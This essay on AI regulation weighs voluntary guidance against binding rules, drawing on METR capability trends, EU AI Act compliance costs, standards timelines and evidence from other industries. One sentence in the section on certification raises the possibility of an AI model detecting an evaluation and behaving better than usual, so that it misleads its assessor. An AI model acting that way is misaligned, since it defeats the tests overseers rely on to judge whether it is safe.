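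About 70% of the time spent on EN 18286 passed before the public enquiry, while experts were writing the draft and, for the first year, legislators were still changing the law. The enquiry, revision and vote then took 255 days, and the Commission's check and citation took another 94. When the enquiry opened, CEN's *prEN 18286* page listed 31 January 2027 as the publication date, so the last stages took about six months less than planned.

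### What a tenfold change does to a rule

The research group METR measures AI progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a one-year revision cycle, that gives

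2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10,

so a committee that starts revising a test when models can handle three-hour tasks will finish when they can handle 30-hour ones.

The tenfold figure is rough. In January, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which would mean a 17-fold increase a year. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans need for each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

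Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A more basic objection is that benchmarks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly. A rule about AI in ordinary office work may therefore go out of date more slowly than METR's trend implies. Hacking is probably closer to the benchmarks, since an attack usually either works or doesn't.

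Suppose a law names a test of 100 one-hour hacking tasks and requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half. Suppose also that each doubling of a model's horizon adds 0.6 to its log-odds of success. After *d* doublings, a model that began at 50% succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6d)).

After one year, there have been 3.3 doublings and the score is 88%. After two years the score is 98%, and a weak new model scores almost as well as a strong one. The law then requires safeguards for nearly every model, including many that add little to what criminals can already do, and the test no longer helps officials identify the most dangerous ones. A test that models must *pass* instead becomes too lenient, because developers train on similar tasks or the answers leak, and soon every model passes.

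A rule that requires a process stays useful longer. "Test each new model with the best available methods and explain your choice" will still make sense when the hour-long tasks are useless. A rule that requires a result, such as not enabling an unskilled person to break into a hospital's network, will also still make sense. NIST seems to be moving this way. In August it published a draft method for organisations to build their own evaluations, which ANSI (2026) contrasts with "one-size-fits-all tests". In June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. NIST says the proof supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security, an approach under which passing a fixed test once would not be enough.

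A duty to use the best available method is harder to enforce than a named test, because an inspector can check a test score in minutes but may argue for months about whether a method was the best available. As a compromise, the law could set out the duty and name the test in an annex that expires after a year unless the regulator renews it. Many high-risk systems do not need such a short cycle. A credit-scoring tool may use statistics that have barely changed in decades, and a good test of whether it treats women fairly could last for years.

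### What compliance costs

Nobody can yet measure what the high-risk rules cost, because they do not apply until December 2027. The most detailed estimates come from the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), which informed the Commission's original proposal. The study assumes a typical system that costs €170,000 to develop and estimates the work each requirement would add.

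| Item | Estimate | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a quality management system from nothing | €193,000–330,000 | Once per company |
| Maintaining it | €71,400 a year | Per company |
| Meeting the technical requirements | Up to €29,277 | Per AI system |
| Assessment by an outside body | €16,800–23,000 | Per AI system, where needed |

Accuracy and robustness made up more than a third of the €29,277, and human oversight was the next largest part. The total is about 17% of the cost of developing the system, but it applies only to a company that would otherwise have done none of the work. In its impact assessment, the Commission assumed that companies already did much of this work and estimated the cost at €6,000–7,000 per system, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. It estimated that human oversight would cost an organisation using the system another €5,000–8,000 a year.

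The added cost of the law depends heavily on what companies would do without it. A bank that already validates its credit models may face costs near the Commission's figure, while a start-up that has never written a test plan could face the full amount. These figures all predate the final Act and the spread of products built on language models, whose accuracy is harder to test.

Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the total cost at €31 billion over five years. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021) replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that Mueller had applied the 17% figure far too widely, since most AI systems are not high-risk and many companies already meet some of the requirements. Their argument is stronger on that point. But Mueller also warned that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, which is roughly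 the sum of the highest set-up cost and one year of maintenance. A firm starting from nothing could face that cost, though few will.

If *F* is a company's fixed cost, *v* is the extra cost of each system and *n* is the number of systems, the average cost per system is

F/n + v.

With the lower set-up estimate and five years of maintenance, *F* is €550,000. A company with one system pays about €579,000 in total, while a company with 20 systems and the same fixed cost pays about €57,000 per system. The larger company would need a more elaborate quality system, so the real gap is probably smaller, but the small firm still has fewer sales to spread the cost over. A firm that already follows ISO 9001 would also pay less, because it can adapt its existing quality system.

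The AI Omnibus tries to reduce the fixed part of compliance costs. According to the Future of Life Institute, it simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized firms. Under its recitals, the Commission may limit duties under the AI Act where a product law already gives equal protection. Companies also now only have to support their staff's AI literacy, where the original Act made them ensure a sufficient level of it. According to the recitals, this changed because the old duty was a particular burden on smaller firms.

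The Commission's best-known savings figure, up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, covers its whole package of digital reforms, including changes to data and privacy rules. It is therefore of little use for estimating how much the AI Omnibus alone would save.

Most of the savings from the postponement are temporary. A company that had not yet started preparing avoids 16 months of maintenance, or about €95,000 on the 2021 figures. It must still pay at least €193,000 to set up its quality system, and delaying that payment by 16 months saves only about €12,000 at 5% interest. A company that prepared on time saves much less. These figures exclude any harm that faulty systems cause people in the meantime.

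### The cost of having no common standard

Without a common standard, companies still have to satisfy their customers. Suppose ten companies each offer diagnostic software to 50 hospitals, and every hospital runs its own review of each product at a cost of €2,000. The 500 reviews would cost €1 million. If all the hospitals accepted one outside assessment of each product, at €20,000, the total would be €200,000. The actual saving would be less than €800,000, because each hospital should still check that the software works on its own patients.

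Conflicting demands can cost more than duplicate ones. One hospital may insist that the software miss no more than 5% of tumours, and another that it give no more than 5% false alarms. Unless the software can meet both limits, the company has to maintain two versions, each with its own tests and records. Developers of the most advanced models have a similar problem because California, New York and the EU set different deadlines for incident reports.

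Voluntary testing has costs too, though taxpayers bear more of them. Britain gave the taskforce that became UK AISI £100 million in initial funding. In the United States, some of the burden fell on Anthropic's customers, who lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days because the government intervened.

### Which model gives companies more certainty

CEN-CENELEC argues that harmonised standards "create legal certainty". EN 18286 provides that certainty for a company's quality management system, as long as the authorities accept the presumption of conformity with Article 17, but it does not specify how accurate the company's product has to be. Companies also need to know when a rule will take effect, and the EU settled its new dates less than a week before the old deadline.

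NIST's guidance is more certain in a narrow sense, because a company that ignores it breaks no law. American developers are less certain about the government's other demands, because the White House has kept its testing framework private and Commerce could send another letter at any time. In the EU, a company may not know exactly what "appropriate" accuracy means, but it can read the rule and appeal against a fine. A firm deciding whether to invest in a product for five years would probably value those protections more than having no formal duty.

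### Evidence from other industries

AI rules are too new for good studies of whether they change what companies do, so the best evidence comes from industries that have had both voluntary and binding rules.

American chemical companies set up a voluntary programme called Responsible Care after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Like the White House's 2023 AI commitments, the programme had no real way at the time to punish members that fell short. The AI commitments cover far fewer companies, however, so it is harder for one to fall short unnoticed.

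The closest parallel to NIST's AI framework is its voluntary cybersecurity framework of 2014. Organisations have adopted it widely, but there is little evidence of what it achieved. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office found that most of the agencies responsible for critical industries had no way to determine how far companies used the framework, and that none had measured the resulting improvements across its sector. The framework may have worked, but the government promoted it for years without learning whether it did. NIST could avoid repeating this with its AI framework by collecting data from the start.

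Binding rules have better evidence than voluntary guidance, especially when somebody enforces them. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California had picked at random for inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that the state had not picked. Random selection makes this strong evidence that inspections caused the fall. The result supports random checks of AI hiring tools, although finding discrimination takes data and time, whereas a safety inspector can see a missing guard on a saw.

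The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows what can happen when enforcement is patchy. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect in May 2018, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors. By the end of the year the overall effect had disappeared, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely. Companies apparently reacted to the law at first and later to the chance of being caught. Market concentration among suppliers also rose by 17% at first, because sites tended to keep the largest ones, including Google and Facebook. These findings carry over well to the AI Act, which also relies on national authorities and large fines, and could also push customers towards big suppliers that look safer.

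Laws that only require disclosure can work too. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* that American state laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches cut identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, and part of it may come from victims who protected themselves after a warning. People who might be harmed by an AI-assisted cyberattack usually have no such chance, so incident reports under SB 53 would have to work mainly by changing what developers do.

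Certification can miss serious fraud, as a medical device case shows. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system and visited it eight times, always by appointment. It did not test the implants or examine the business records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine such records, though they had to act on signs of a problem (*Schmitt*, C-219/15). By then the EU had begun to require unannounced audits.

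An AI company could deceive an assessor more easily than PIP did, because it can swap one model for another in seconds. It might also mislead an assessor by accident, if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual. The AI Act lets notified bodies demand data and run tests, which would help, but the provider still chooses and pays the body that assesses it.

Letting companies choose and pay their own auditors is a problem in itself. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the plants chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors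 reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. European notified bodies face more supervision than Gujarat's auditors did, so the effect would probably be smaller, but the EU could copy the method at little cost.

Strict checks before sale also seem to matter. Hwang, Sokolov, Franklin and Kesselheim (2016) followed 309 medical devices approved in the EU, where notified bodies made the decision. Of these, 206 were also approved in the United States, where a government agency decided. Among the 232 devices approved first or only in the EU, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 approved first in the United States. Manufacturers may have taken their riskier devices to Europe first, which would explain some of the gap. Both systems were legally binding, so legal force cannot explain the difference, which suggests that the quality of the check matters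 a great deal once a rule is binding.

### Competition, premature rules and the prospect of law

Competition can undo voluntary restraint even when every company would prefer that all of them be careful. Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend an extra month testing a model. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the first developer, and the second faces the same choice.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
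|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 10 | 4 |
| Developer skips the tests | 13 | 6 |

The developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip them and get 6 each, although each would get 10 if both tested. If the expected penalty for skipping were more than 3, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

The usual reply is that companies compete more than once. If each tests for as long as the other does, a developer that cheats gains 3 now and loses 4 in every later round. Cheating stops being worthwhile once a developer values the next round at more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the current one. Voluntary restraint can therefore last among a few companies that watch each other closely. It is fragile if cheating is hard to see or newcomers keep arriving, and especially if a developer thinks winning the current round will put it permanently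 ahead.

Fixing a rule too early is also risky, as European car testing shows. The EU tied its binding limits on carbon dioxide emissions to a laboratory test that dated largely from the 1970s, and carmakers learned to do well on it. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), new cars' real emissions were about 9% above the official figures in 2001 and 42% above them in 2015. The EU began to replace the test only in 2017, and the change was difficult partly because carmakers had designed cars and legislators had set limits around the old one.

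Defenders of early rules can point out that real emissions still fell, though by much less than the official figures showed, and that nobody could have measured the gap without a test. Waiting can also entrench bad tests, because customers and journalists will use whatever benchmark the companies advertise. But the risk is greater for AI than for cars because developers can train a model directly on a test, and 16 years would be far too long to keep the same test.

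The credible prospect of a law can improve companies' conduct before the law exists. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups, where companies had more reason to expect strict regulation. The EU's code of practice fits this pattern, since most leading developers signed it within weeks of the legal duties taking effect.

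Companies may also do just enough to persuade legislators that no law is necessary, and then stop. The effect of threatening legislation depends on whether companies believe the threat. Britain's unkept promise of binding rules and the EU's postponement have made it less credible.

### When each model works better

| Condition | Favours voluntary guidance | Favours binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity of measurement | Experts still disagree about how to test | A reliable test exists, or the duty needs no test |
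| Severity and reversibility of harm | Mistakes are small and easy to correct | Mistakes could kill people or cannot be undone |
| Number of firms | A few companies that can watch each other | Many companies, or strong pressure to cut corners |
| Regulator's expertise | Officials are still learning the subject | Officials can check the work and defend a decision in court |

These conditions often favour different approaches. Many companies make hiring software, no institute will ever test most of it, and rejected applicants rarely find out why they were rejected. These facts favour binding rules, even though experts have not agreed on one measure of fairness. The law can still require providers to keep records, measure error rates for different groups and explain the results, because none of these tasks depends on that agreement.

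The choice between guidance and binding rules is harder for the most advanced models. Guidance looks better because only a handful of companies develop these models and, as NIST wrote in January, consistent practices for valid, transparent evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". But learning from mistakes is a poor strategy when a model could help someone start an epidemic and nobody can recall published weights. The risk of severe, irreversible harm is a good reason to make some duties binding early, starting with those least likely to go out of date: testing before release, giving outsiders access, and reporting what went wrong. The choice of test can stay in guidance until the methods are settled.

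How strictly a government should bind companies also depends on the expertise it can hire. If inexpert officials write guidance, they waste some readers' time, but companies can ignore the bad parts. If they set a binding pass mark, companies must meet it even if the test measures the wrong thing. The AI Office's 36 model evaluators could probably enforce a duty to hand over test results. They would find it much harder to convince a court that the limit should be 40 successful attacks out of 100 rather than 41.
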